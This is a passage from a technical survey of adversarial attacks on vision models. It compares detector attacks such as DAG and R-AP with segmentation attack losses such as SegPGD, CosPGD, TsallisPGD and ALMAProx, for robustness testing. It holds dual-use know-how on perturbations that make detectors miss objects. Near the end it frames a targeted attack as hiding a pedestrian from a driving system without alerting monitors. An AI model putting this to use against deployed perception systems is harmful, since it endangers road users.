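Xie and colleagues then tested each perturbation on networks they had not used to generate it. Its success depended mostly on whether the two networks shared a backbone.

| Perturbation built on | Applied to | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet, VOC 2007 | the same design, trained on more data | 61.07 | 22.15 |
| FCN, VGG-16 | DeepLab, VGG-16 (segmentation) | 70.72 | 45.16 |
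| FCN, VGG-16 | Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 (detection) | 68.88 | 56.33 |
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet, VOC 2007 | Faster R-CNN, VGG-16, VOC 2007 | 69.14 | 66.01 |
| FCN, VGG-16 | DeepLab, ResNet-101 (segmentation) | 76.11 | 73.98 |

For attacks transferred to the VGG-16 detector, sharing a backbone mattered more than sharing a task. A perturbation built on a segmentation network with VGG-16 lowered the detector's score by 12.6 points, while one built on another Faster R-CNN with a different backbone lowered it by only about 3. The two rows used different test images, so their clean scores differ slightly.

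The high transfer in the first row could have come from overlapping training images, since the larger training set includes the smaller one. Xie and colleagues checked this with two ZFNet detectors trained on separate sets of images, and the perturbation still cut mAP from 56.03 to 25.40.

To attack a network they had no access to, they added together perturbations built from several known networks. Their main result is on R-FCN with a ResNet-101 backbone, a two-stage detector that was not used to build the perturbations. Four single perturbations, from two detectors and two segmentation networks, each lowered its mAP from 80.20 to between 73.86 and 77.09. The sum of all four lowered it to 64.52.

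That test used only 110 images, because Xie and colleagues excluded images the networks had been trained on. A more reliable figure comes from the full VOC 2007 test set, where a smaller combination of two detector perturbations lowered the same R-FCN's score from 78.06 to 67.25.

A sum of several perturbations is also larger than any one of them. Size alone does not explain the result, since shuffling the two-part sum left mAP at 77.71. But the experiments do not include the fairest comparison, a single perturbation scaled up to the size of the sum. Adding a source also does not always help. A perturbation built on FCN with VGG-16 left a second, differently trained FCN-VGG at 16.36 mIoU, and adding the AlexNet perturbation raised it to 17.59.

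By current standards this is weak transfer, and modern black-box attacks use other means to carry a perturbation from one model to another.

### Attacking the region proposal network itself

Li and colleagues started from the fact that many detectors of the time, including Faster R-CNN and R-FCN, used an RPN. So did instance segmentation models such as Mask R-CNN, which outline each separate object. If the RPN produced no usable boxes, every later stage would fail, whatever its design.

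R-AP works only on positive proposals, which it defines as those with an IoU above 0.1 with a true object and an objectness score $s_j$ above 0.4. An indicator $z_j$ is 1 for these and 0 for the rest. The attack minimises the sum of two losses. The label loss lowers the objectness scores:

$$L_{label} = \sum_{j} z_j \log(s_j)$$

The shape loss drags the RPN's four corrections to each box (for its centre, width and height) towards a false value τ:

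$$L_{shape} = \sum_{j} z_j\left[(\Delta x_j - \tau)^2 + (\Delta y_j - \tau)^2 + (\Delta w_j - \tau)^2 + (\Delta h_j - \tau)^2\right]$$

Li and colleagues set the false offset τ to 100,000. No correction could come close to that value, but much smaller changes are enough to spoil a box. In Faster R-CNN the width and height corrections are logarithmic, so raising both by 1 makes a box 2.7 times as wide and as high. If the box had fitted its object perfectly, its IoU with the object would fall to 0.14. The huge offset serves to push all four corrections upwards with nearly constant force for as long as the attack runs.

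It also has a side effect that the paper does not discuss. The gradient of the shape loss carries a factor of about 2τ, or 200,000. The score $s_j$ comes from a sigmoid function, so the matching factor in the label loss is $1 - s_j$, which never exceeds 1 and is only 0.01 for a proposal that scores 0.99. If the losses are implemented as written, the shape loss dominates their sum and the label loss hardly affects the perturbation. The paper does not test either loss alone, so its results do not show how much the label loss contributed. Li and colleagues report that every run went to the limit of 210 iterations. The attack stops early if no positive proposals are left, so some must have survived in each image.

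Each iteration rescales the gradient to a fixed L2 norm of 30 and clips the image to valid pixel values. The attack would also stop if the image's peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) fell below 30 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 8 grey levels. This threshold limits the average change, so a few pixels can change much more.

### What R-AP achieved

The test used 3,000 images from COCO and five versions of Faster R-CNN with different backbones. On the VGG-16 version, a perturbation built on that detector's own RPN cut mAP from 59.2 to 5.1 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The drop was a little smaller for the deeper networks. With ResNet-152, mAP fell from 64.8 to 17.3. Gaussian noise, the baseline, lowered mAP by less than one point on all five versions.

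Li and colleagues presented R-AP as a black-box attack on any model that uses an RPN, but a single perturbation was only partly effective. The best one lowered the unseen R-FCN's score from 60.1 to 52.0. Adding the perturbations from all five RPNs and halving the sum lowered it to 47.0, and the same combination lowered Mask R-CNN's score from 60.3 to 43.6. Unlike Xie and colleagues, they also compared the perturbations at equal PSNR. The combined one was still the strongest against R-FCN, so its advantage there did not come from being larger.

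However, the combination weakened the attack on the VGG-16 detector, leaving an mAP of 37.5, compared with 5.1 under that detector's own perturbation. R-FCN still found a large share of the objects, with an mAP of 47.0, which hardly fits the claim that spoiling the RPN degrades every model built on one. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) also describes R-AP's transfer as poor.

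### DAG and R-AP on the same detector

The original papers used different datasets and different limits on perturbation size, so their results don't show which attack is stronger. Two later groups each ran both attacks on the same detector. Chow and colleagues used Faster R-CNN with VGG-16, and Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *NumbOD*, used a ResNet-50 version.

| Test of Faster R-CNN | Clean mAP | Under DAG | Under R-AP |
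|---|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues, VGG-16, VOC | 67.37 | 3.56 | 4.78 |
| Zhou and colleagues, ResNet-50, VOC | 74.45 | 5.44 | 47.46 |
| Zhou and colleagues, ResNet-50, COCO | 50.98 | 3.36 | 11.30 |

DAG did slightly better in the first test and much better in the second. It also changed the images less. In the first test, the largest change to any value averaged about 6/255 for DAG and 21/255 for R-AP. Zhou and colleagues limited DAG to 8/255 and ran R-AP with its original settings, and they also measured much more distortion from R-AP.

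It is unclear why R-AP did so badly on VOC in the second test. The two groups used different backbones, and perhaps different implementations. One general weakness of the approach is that the RPN passes on its highest-*ranked* boxes, so the same boxes go through if an attack lowers all objectness scores without changing their order. The second stage still works, and it needs only one well-placed proposal to find the object and correct the box. An attack on the RPN therefore has to spoil nearly all the good proposals, whereas DAG attacks the classification that decides the final label.

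DAG's loss, by contrast, contains only class scores, so it can leave a correct box in place with a wrong label. In each image's permutation, exactly one object class maps to "background" and the others map to other objects. DAG is therefore mostly a mislabelling attack and would be a poor choice for testing whether pedestrians can disappear. R-AP targets the boxes but doesn't control whether they vanish or merely fit badly. Li and colleagues suggested combining the two attacks because they act on different stages of the detector.

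Neither attack is fast. Chow and colleagues measured 8.0 seconds per image for DAG and 4.0 for R-AP, while Nguyen and colleagues cite an evaluation in which both took a minute or more. Such timings depend heavily on hardware and code.

Both attacks also weaken when the images are resized or the detector is a one-stage model. Chow and colleagues built perturbations for images of 600 × 600 pixels, then resized the perturbed images. Enlarged to 800 × 800, the R-AP images gave an mAP of 50.12 and the DAG images 13.75. Reduced to 300 × 300, they gave 58.45 and 62.89, close to the clean score of 65.33. If a system resizes its input before detection, testing it with an attack that ignores the resizing can therefore make the detector look far more robust than it is. The same perturbations had almost no effect on one-stage detectors, which have no RPN. YOLOv3 scored 83.43 on clean images, 81.21 under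 DAG and 81.80 under R-AP.

In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, plain PGD with the same 8/255 limit reduced the ResNet-50 detector's score to 3.96 on COCO and 7.46 on VOC, while DAG reduced it to 3.36 and 5.44. DAG's wrong labels, active set and dense proposals together therefore lowered the score by at most about two points more than plain PGD did. Zhou and colleagues' own attack, NumbOD, reduced it to 0.38 and 0.54.

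### Which detectors still use proposals

Two-stage detectors are still in use. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, lists them as one of the two dominant families, and *Corrupting Attention* (2026) counts them as one of three, alongside one-stage and transformer detectors. Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN all have an RPN. *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), a survey, describes Detectron, a software framework that supports Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, as a common way to build such detectors.

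A detector's family name does not reliably indicate whether DAG or R-AP will run on it, though. Sparse R-CNN, for example, counts as a two-stage detector, but it learns a small set of proposals in training and has no RPN to attack.

Researchers also still test attacks on Faster R-CNN. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) tests a current ResNet-50 version alongside YOLO26, a recent one-stage detector, to see whether an attack that removes pedestrians works on both designs. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (2026) runs untargeted, vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling attacks on Faster R-CNN with BDD100K, a set of driving images. At a given budget, all four attacks did similar damage, though fabrication did slightly less. Non-adversarial disturbances such as Gaussian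 noise had no effect on accuracy below a strength of 4.

Later attacks that do go after the RPN have changed its loss. *G-UAP* (2019) drops the separate wrong label for each proposal and trains one perturbation for all images that makes the RPN take objects for background. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) keeps both of R-AP's aims but multiplies the box term by each proposal's confidence score. A proposal that already scores near zero then adds almost nothing to that term, and the attack can concentrate on the boxes that would still reach the second stage. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) suppresses the outputs of the RPN and of the second stage together, much as Li and colleagues had proposed. Its attack on Faster R-CNN cut AP from 1.0 to 0.21. (The last two are physical attacks, but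 their losses would work equally well on pixels.)

Most newer digital attacks do not depend on proposals. TOG, by Chow and colleagues, uses the detector's training losses. It lowered the VGG-16 detector's score to 2.64 in the test where DAG lowered it to 3.56, and took 1.7 seconds per image. NumbOD uses the detector's final outputs, choosing the predicted boxes that best fit each object. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, 2025) presents AFOG, which learns where to concentrate the perturbation and works on both convolutional and transformer detectors. An attack that reruns the whole detector at every step also gets new proposals each time, so it needs DAG's dense set less.

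Large benchmarks show the same preference. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) compares 61 detectors using only PGD and the closely related BIM, because attacks written for one kind of detector would need adapting to each of the others. The scores are therefore comparable across designs, but they measure only relative robustness. For a single two-stage detector, a tester should start with PGD on the full training loss and then add at least one attack written for detectors, since NumbOD reduced accuracy far more than PGD did at the same limit.

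## Choosing the loss when every pixel has to be wrong

PGD on the training loss is a sensible first attack on a detector but a poor one on a segmentation model. The usual segmentation loss is cross-entropy averaged over all pixels, which directs most of the perturbation at pixels the model already gets wrong. Most stronger attacks keep PGD's update and change only each pixel's weight in the loss.

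### Why cross-entropy stalls

A segmentation model computes a raw score (logit) for each of K classes at every pixel, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If p is the probability of the true class, the cross-entropy loss is −log p, which has no upper limit. Lowering p from 0.01 to 0.001 at a pixel that is already misclassified adds 2.3 to the loss without changing the label, while flipping a correct pixel by lowering p from 0.9 to 0.4 adds only 0.8.

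The gradients have the same bias. The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is p − 1 for the true class and the predicted probability for every other class. Croce, Singh and Hein, in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, use this to bound the length of a pixel's gradient with respect to its logits u:

$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p)^2 \;\le\; \|\nabla_u L_{CE}\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1-p)^2 + (1-p)$$

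The squared length is (1 − p)² plus the sum of the squared probabilities of the wrong classes. Those probabilities add up to 1 − p, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, which gives the lower bound. Each square is at most the probability itself, which gives the upper bound. A tighter upper bound is 2(1 − p)², reached when one wrong class holds all the remaining probability. The length is therefore roughly 1 − p, and it grows as the prediction gets worse.

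A correct pixel with p = 0.9 has a gradient of about 0.1, and a wrong pixel with p = 0.01 has one of about 0.99, so the wrong pixel counts about ten times as much. Suppose that brightening one value in the image would push nine such correct pixels towards an error and one such wrong pixel back towards its true class, and that the logits of all ten respond equally strongly. The nine contribute +0.9 in total and the one contributes −0.99. PGD follows the sign of the sum, which is negative, so it darkens the value and moves the nine correct pixels further from an error.

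*SegPGD* found this imbalance when it tracked the loss during an attack on a model trained on adversarial examples. Misclassified pixels accounted for most of the total loss.

This problem affects only attacks that accept any wrong label. When an attack aims at a chosen label, PGD lowers the cross-entropy for that label, and a pixel's gradient shrinks towards zero as its prediction approaches the label. In *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022) searched for the smallest budget at which PGD with cross-entropy could change the predicted labels of 99% of the pixels in Cityscapes street scenes. On a DeepLabV3+ model, the version that accepted any wrong label failed on more than half the images at every budget, while the version that aimed at a chosen label map succeeded with a median budget of 3.49/255.

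### SegPGD: split the pixels into right and wrong

SegPGD computes one loss over the set of correct pixels, $P^T$, and another over the set of wrong pixels, $P^F$, and shifts the balance between them during the attack:

$$L = \frac{1-\lambda}{HW}\sum_{j\in P^T} L_j + \frac{\lambda}{HW}\sum_{k\in P^F} L_k, \qquad \lambda(t)=\frac{t-1}{2T}$$

Here t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. In the first step λ is 0, so only correctly classified pixels count toward the loss. By the last step λ is almost 1/2, so correctly and incorrectly classified pixels count nearly equally.

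*SegPGD* reports that keeping λ at 0 throughout, as DAG's active set does, works less well than the linear schedule, because later steps can turn neglected wrong pixels back into correct ones. Fixed values between 0 and 0.5 did not reliably help either, while two curved schedules did about as well as the linear one.

But the schedule brings the original problem back quite early. In a 100-step attack, the wrong pixel from the example outweighs the correct one again from step 20, and by step 50 it weighs 3.3 times as much.

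### CosPGD: weight each pixel by its confidence

Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, object to the hard split. It treats a pixel that is barely wrong like one that is hopelessly wrong, and a pixel's weight jumps whenever its label flips, which can make the gradient change direction from step to step. CosPGD instead multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between its predicted probabilities **p** and the true label, written as a vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere:

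$$L = \sum_i \cos(\mathbf{p}_i, \mathbf{y}_i)\, L_{CE,i}, \qquad \cos(\mathbf{p}_i,\mathbf{y}_i)=\frac{p_i}{\|\mathbf{p}_i\|_2}$$

This weight is close to 1 for a confidently correct pixel and falls smoothly towards 0 for a confidently wrong one, so the attack needs no schedule.

Implementing the formula literally means differentiating the cosine as well as the loss. When p is small, the product of weight and loss is roughly −p log p, which rises with p, so the attack would make a confidently wrong pixel less wrong. Treating the cosine as a fixed weight within each step avoids this.

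On DeepLabV3 with a perturbation budget of about 8/255, 100 steps of PGD reduced mIoU on PASCAL VOC to 6.79%, while SegPGD reduced it to 2.69% and CosPGD to almost 0%. Running too few steps can also rank models wrongly. PSPNet looked more robust than DeepLabV3 after three steps of SegPGD, but less robust from five steps on. Under CosPGD, DeepLabV3 looked more robust from the start.

Scores from different papers are again hard to compare. For plain PGD on VOC, with 100 steps and the same step size and budget, *SegPGD* reports 2.85% on its own DeepLabV3, while *CosPGD* reports 6.79%. That gap is about as large as the gap between PGD and SegPGD in the *CosPGD* results.

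### Masked cross-entropy and Jensen-Shannon divergence

Croce and colleagues propose two other losses. Masked cross-entropy drops every wrong pixel:

$$L_{MCE} = \mathbb{1}[\text{pixel is correct}]\cdot L_{CE}$$

This is SegPGD with λ fixed at 0, the setting that *SegPGD* advises against. Even so, it was the best of five single losses for lowering pixel accuracy in 11 of 18 tests. The results may disagree because Croce and colleagues used a better optimiser than plain PGD. They also conjecture that the budget matters, which fits their results. With a large budget, most wrong pixels would end up far from the decision boundary and seldom revert, so the attack could safely ignore them. With a small budget, many would stay close to the boundary, so the attack could not ignore them.

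The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence measures the distance between two probability distributions, here the prediction and the true label. It compares each with their average **m**:

$$L_{JS} = \tfrac12 D_{KL}(\mathbf{p}\,\|\,\mathbf{m}) + \tfrac12 D_{KL}(\mathbf{y}\,\|\,\mathbf{m}), \qquad \mathbf{m}=\tfrac12(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{y})$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Unlike cross-entropy, the JS loss has a maximum (log 2), and its gradient goes to zero as p does. In an attack on a classifier this would be a serious flaw, because a confidently wrong prediction would give the attacker almost no gradient. In segmentation it is useful, because pixels contribute less to the gradient as they become more wrong, so the attack doesn't need a mask to exclude them.

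### TsallisPGD: move the emphasis during the attack

Matyasko and colleagues published TsallisPGD in May 2026. It uses a family of losses with one adjustable parameter, q:

$$L_q(p) = \frac{1-p^{\,1-q}}{1-q}$$

As q approaches 1, this loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. Its derivative is −p^(−q), which is the cross-entropy derivative, −1/p, multiplied by p^(1−q), so each pixel's gradient keeps its cross-entropy direction and only its weight changes. With q = −1, the extra factor is p². The two example pixels then get weights of 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.081 and 0.0001 × 0.99 ≈ 0.0001, so the correct pixel now has about 800 times the weight of the wrong one.

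The table gives the weights of both pixels under each loss when a single wrong class holds all the remaining probability. The weights omit a constant factor of √2.

| Loss | Factor on the cross-entropy gradient | Correct pixel, p = 0.9 | Wrong pixel, p = 0.01 | Heavier pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 0.10 | 0.99 | wrong, 10 times |
| SegPGD, first step | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | 0.10 | 0 | only the correct one counts |
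| SegPGD, halfway | 0.75 if correct, 0.25 if wrong | 0.075 | 0.25 | wrong, 3.3 times |
| CosPGD | p/‖**p**‖ | 0.099 | 0.010 | correct, 10 times |
| Masked cross-entropy | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | 0.10 | 0 | only the correct one counts |
| JS divergence | ½ p log(1 + 1/p) | 0.034 | 0.023 | correct, 1.5 times |
| Tsallis, q = 0 | p | 0.090 | 0.0099 | correct, 9 times |
| Tsallis, q = −1 | p² | 0.081 | 0.0001 | correct, 800 times |
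| Tsallis, q = −2 | p³ | 0.073 | 0.000001 | correct, 74,000 times |

The weight peaks at p = (1 − q)/(2 − q), which is 0.75 for q = −2, 0.5 for q = 0 and 0 for cross-entropy. A low q emphasises confident pixels, as Matyasko and colleagues describe, but only by reducing the weight of the others. A pixel with p = 0.99 has a weight of about 0.01 under both cross-entropy and q = −2.

No single q was best in every test. On a hardened VOC model, q = −1 left 31.5% of pixels correct at a budget of 12/255, while q = 1 left 52.4%. At 4/255, q = 0.5 was best, and q = −3 did worse than plain cross-entropy. The attack therefore raises q linearly during the run. Matyasko and colleagues tried six ranges on held-out images, and −2 to 1 had the best average rank. With this range, the attack first emphasizes pixels that the model classifies correctly with fairly high confidence. It ends with ordinary cross-entropy,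 much as SegPGD ends with nearly equal weights.

### Lowering mIoU instead of accuracy

All these losses aim at pixel accuracy. An attack that aims at mIoU has to deal with the fact that testers usually compute it over the whole test set, so the effect of changing one image depends on all the others. Croce and colleagues get around this with an upper bound. For a class s, let TP, FP and FN be the true positives, false positives and false negatives, counted in pixels over all images, and let $N_s$ = TP + FN be the number of pixels that truly belong to the class. The predicted and true regions together cover $N_s$ + FP pixels, and leaving FP out of the denominator can only make the fraction larger:

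$$\mathrm{IoU}_s = \frac{TP_s}{N_s+FP_s} \;\le\; \frac{TP_s}{N_s} = \mathrm{Acc}_s$$

Averaging over the classes shows that mIoU can't exceed class-balanced accuracy, the mean of the per-class accuracies. This mean is a plain sum over pixels in which each correct pixel of class s counts $1/N_s$ (divided by the number of classes), so an attacker can lower it one image at a time. The matching loss is balanced masked cross-entropy:

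$$L_{MCE\text{-}Bal} = \frac{1}{N_y}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{pixel is correct}]\cdot L_{CE}$$

Croce and colleagues count $N_y$, the number of pixels whose true class is $y$, in the training images to avoid using information from the test set.

In the street scene with 9,900 road pixels and 100 pedestrian pixels, balanced accuracy gives a pedestrian pixel 99 times the weight of a road pixel. Mislabelling 50 pedestrian pixels lowers it by 0.25, while mislabelling 50 road pixels lowers it by about 0.0025.

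The bound does not account for how much false positives can lower a class's IoU. Suppose the model labels the whole scene correctly, and an attack then turns 100 road pixels into "pedestrian". Balanced accuracy drops only from 1 to 0.995, but the pedestrian IoU falls to 100/200, and the mIoU falls to 0.745. This loss therefore gives almost no reward for creating false pedestrians. It still works well in practice, with the lowest mIoU of the five single losses in 15 of 18 tests.

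### Step size and a shrinking radius

The optimiser matters about as much as the loss. Plain PGD uses a fixed step size, which the attacker has to tune for each budget. AutoPGD (APGD), a version designed for classifiers, adjusts the step size automatically when progress stalls. It measures progress by the loss, which is a problem when the loss is masked, because a pixel that flips drops out of the sum and the loss can fall just when the attack succeeds. Croce and colleagues therefore apply the mask only when they compute the gradient.

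They also found that attacks sometimes stopped making progress at the intended budget, although a large enough budget brought accuracy to zero. They therefore start with a larger budget and shrink it. Of 300 steps, the first 90 use twice the intended ε, the next 90 use 1.5 times, and the last 120 use ε itself. At each change, the attack clips the current perturbation to the new limit and continues. With the same total number of steps, this worked better than both a constant budget and three random restarts in almost every case.

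Comparing two papers gives an idea of how much the optimiser adds. Croce and colleagues ran CosPGD and SegPGD with plain PGD for 300 steps on their hardened VOC model, and at 12/255 the attacks left 56.6% and 45.3% of pixels correct, respectively. Matyasko and colleagues ran both losses on the same model with APGD and the shrinking radius, also for 300 steps, and got 34.6% and 35.9%. Some of the difference for CosPGD may come from the code, because Croce and colleagues wrote their own version and describe it with a sigmoid instead of the softmax. But the better optimiser probably explains part of the lead that Croce and colleagues report for their own losses.

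### SEA: keep the worst result for each image

The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA), also by Croce and colleagues, attacks each image for 300 steps with each of three losses (masked cross-entropy, balanced masked cross-entropy and JS divergence) and keeps the most damaging result. For pixel accuracy, this is the result with the lowest accuracy on that image.

The choice is harder for mIoU because the best attack for one image depends on the attacks chosen for all the others. SEA starts with the single attack that gives the lowest mIoU over the whole test set. It then goes through the images in random order and switches an image to another attack whenever that lowers the overall mIoU. The search stops when a full round passes without lowering the mIoU, usually after 5 to 10 rounds. It may miss the best combination, so the true worst-case mIoU can be slightly lower.

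These results are for the hardened VOC model, a UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T backbone, which scores 92.7% accuracy on clean images. Each cell gives pixel accuracy and then mIoU.

| Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked cross-entropy | 89.2 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 40.6 | 31.5 / 10.3 |
| Balanced masked cross-entropy | 90.4 / 67.4 | 77.4 / 38.4 | 36.9 / 6.7 |
| JS divergence | 88.7 / 64.9 | 73.9 / 41.3 | 38.6 / 15.1 |
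| SEA | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 | 28.1 / 5.5 |

SEA outperforms each of its component attacks on both measures at 8/255 and 12/255, so different images are vulnerable to different losses. It requires three full runs. Increasing the steps per run from 300 to 500 lowered the scores by only about 0.1 points.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* takes the ensemble further and keeps the worst of ten attacks per image. No attack dominated the others. One of the ten uses a single cosine similarity between the model's logits and the true label map, and it tended to be the strongest on ordinary models, while SEA's losses did better on hardened ones. (That test used an earlier SEA with four losses, so results labelled "SEA" can come from different sets of attacks.)

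### The 300-step comparison of 2026

Matyasko and colleagues compared six losses using the same optimiser, shrinking radius and number of steps (300). They ranked the attacks in 21 settings, made up of seven models at three budgets each. The first four columns of numbers are scores on the hardened VOC model, and the last two are average ranks over all 21 settings, where 1 is best.

| Loss | Accuracy, 4/255 | Accuracy, 8/255 | Accuracy, 12/255 | mIoU, 12/255 | Rank, accuracy | Rank, mIoU |
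|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.0 | 77.2 | 53.1 | 23.2 | 5.95 | 5.86 |
| SegPGD | 88.7 | 73.0 | 35.9 | 11.6 | 4.05 | 3.52 |
| JS divergence | 88.7 | 74.0 | 38.4 | 15.2 | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| CosPGD | 88.8 | 73.1 | 34.6 | 12.6 | 2.81 | 2.57 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 89.2 | 73.8 | 31.5 | 10.1 | 2.43 | 2.76 |
| TsallisPGD | 88.7 | 72.8 | 30.7 | 9.7 | 1.38 | 1.57 |

At a perturbation budget of 12/255, abandoning cross-entropy matters far more than which loss replaces it. Every alternative lowered accuracy by at least 14 points more than cross-entropy did, while TsallisPGD beat masked cross-entropy by only 0.8 points. At 4/255, the budget used to harden this model, all six losses were within half a point of one another.

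TsallisPGD was best or tied for best in 16 of the 21 settings for accuracy and in 13 for mIoU. It lost most clearly on a hardened PSPNet for Cityscapes at 1/255, where it left 4.1% of pixels correct and masked cross-entropy left 2.7%. CosPGD had the lowest mIoU on that model at 0.25/255 and 1/255. TsallisPGD lost in several other settings by 0.1 points. Average ranks don't reflect the size of these margins, since a win by 0.1 points counts as much as a win by 10.

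The comparison also omits the balanced loss, the strongest single attack on mIoU in the earlier tests. Both papers tested the same three hardened models at 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255. The balanced loss reached a lower mIoU than TsallisPGD in seven of these nine cases. On the VOC model at 12/255, mIoU fell to 6.7% under the balanced loss, 9.7% under TsallisPGD and 5.5% under the full SEA. TsallisPGD is therefore a good choice for a single run aimed at accuracy, but it doesn't replace the ensemble.

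### EroSeg: spread out from the uncertain pixels

EroSeg, which *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* introduced in January 2026, begins with the pixels that are easiest to flip. Its first target set contains the correct pixels whose confidence is below 0.8. The threshold then rises at every step t:

$$\tau_t = 1-(1-\tau_0)\,e^{-\beta t}, \qquad \tau_0=\beta=0.8$$

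EroSeg aims to overcome the model's smoothing by letting errors spread from weak spots into stable regions. It also weights foreground pixels at 0.7 and background pixels at 0.3.

With these settings, the threshold is 0.91 after one step, 0.98 after three and above 0.996 after five. The gradual spread therefore lasts only the first few steps, after which the attack is close to masked cross-entropy with extra weight on the foreground.

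The evidence for starting with uncertain pixels is also ambiguous. In a preliminary test, attacking only the correctly classified pixels with a confidence of 1 had almost no effect, which the paper takes as a sign that these pixels are stable. But under cross-entropy, the gradient for a correct pixel with confidence p is about 1 − p, which is practically zero for these pixels, so the attack would have had little gradient to follow even if they were easy to flip.

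On VOC, with a budget of 8/255, EroSeg brought the mIoU of DeepLabV3 and PSPNet below 3% within only ten steps, outperforming PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and a region-based attack called RP-PGD. The paper does not test it against masked cross-entropy or SEA, so how it compares with the strongest attacks is unknown.

### ALMAProx: fix the damage and minimise the change

All the attacks so far fix the budget and maximise the damage. ALMAProx, by Rony and colleagues, does the reverse and looks for the smallest perturbation δ that makes the pixels wrong:

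$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_k f(x+\delta)_{k,i} \ne y_i \ \text{ for every pixel } i$$

Here $f(x+\delta)_{k,i}$ is the logit of class k at pixel i. The perturbed image must also stay within the valid pixel range. A Cityscapes image of 2,048 × 1,024 pixels gives more than two million constraints, and a few pixels that are hard to misclassify could make the whole perturbation larger. Rony and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful once 99% of the labelled pixels are misclassified.

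Each of the 500 iterations has four parts:

1. **Measure each pixel's margin.** This is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. It turns negative when the pixel becomes wrong.
2. **Penalise the pixels that are still correct.** Every pixel has its own multiplier, which grows while the pixel resists. This is the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard way of handling constraints.
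3. **Drop the hardest pixels.** The share that the attack ignores grows from zero to 1% over the run, so their multipliers cannot keep rising and enlarge the perturbation.
4. **Take a gradient step on the penalties, then shrink the perturbation.** The shrinking, called a proximal step, lowers the ceiling on the largest change.

The proximal step clips the perturbation at the ceiling β that minimises λβ plus half the squared distance between the clipped and current perturbations, where λ is the step size. Suppose two pixel values change by 3 and 1 grey levels and λ is 1. Minimising ½(3 − β)² + β gives β = 2, so the larger change, which sets the l-infinity norm, shrinks to 2 and the other stays at 1.

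The perturbations ALMAProx found on ordinary models were tiny. The table gives the largest change to any pixel in each image, in grey levels, as a median across images, with failed attacks counted as 255. For the PGD rows, Rony and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation budget that worked.

| Attack | DeepLabV3+, VOC | DeepLabV3+, Cityscapes | SegFormer-B3, Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
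| PGD, cross-entropy | 80.1 | 255 | 255 |
| PGD, margin loss | 7.2 | 17.8 | 84.2 |
| DAG, larger step size | 5.7 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| ALMAProx | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

Rounding to an 8-bit image file would erase perturbations as small as the ALMAProx medians, or any within a budget of 0.25/255, so results at these sizes measure only how close the decision boundary is. Rony and colleagues acknowledge that their attack does not produce valid 8-bit images.

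ALMAProx is much weaker on hardened models. Croce and colleagues ran it on 160 VOC images and counted how often it failed to make 99% of pixels wrong within a given budget. On an ordinary model, it did about as well as masked cross-entropy and SEA. On the hardened model at 32/255, it failed on 77% of the images, while masked cross-entropy failed on none. They used ALMAProx's default settings, whose step sizes start at about a quarter of a grey level. Larger steps might help when the necessary perturbation is 100 times bigger, but they did not test this.

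### Which formulation to use

A fixed budget is the better test of a claim such as "70% accuracy at 8/255", because it measures the quantity claimed. It is also the safer choice for hardened models, given how ALMAProx performed on one, and for any system in which partial damage matters. The 99% criterion treats an image with 90% of its pixels wrong as a failed attack. It can also count an attack as a success when the important part of the image is intact. In the street scene, the pedestrian covers 1% of the pixels, so an attack could meet the criterion and leave the whole pedestrian correctly labelled.

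Minimising the perturbation is more informative than fixing a budget when that budget would break every model completely. The performance of ordinary segmentation models falls to nearly zero at 8/255, so that budget can't rank them. ALMAProx can still separate them. On VOC, its median perturbation is 0.32 grey levels for DeepLabV3+ and 0.51 for HRNet. One run also covers all budgets, because the share of images broken at any budget can be calculated from the minimal perturbations.

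The accuracy of that list depends on the attack. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) explains, for classifiers, that each distance such an attack finds is an upper bound on the true minimum. A weak attack therefore makes the model look more robust than it is, as it does with a fixed budget.

Computing time may determine the choice of attack for large images. With 500 iterations, attacking the Cityscapes validation set took Rony and colleagues about 24 hours on their largest model, or nearly three minutes per image. For a model of unknown robustness, a tester can run a minimum-perturbation attack such as ALMAProx on a small sample to find the range in which the model starts to fail, then run SEA and TsallisPGD on the full test set at two or three budgets in that range. If ALMAProx finds nothing at small budgets, the tester also needs to run a few fixed-budget attacks on the sample before concluding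 that the model is robust at those budgets.

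## Forcing a chosen segmentation, and one perturbation for every image

An attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian from a driving system needs a plausible false label map, because random errors would alert whoever monitors the output. In a targeted segmentation attack, the attacker supplies a complete false label map and lowers the cross-entropy between that map and the model's prediction. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, did this with a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image.

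### Making the false label map

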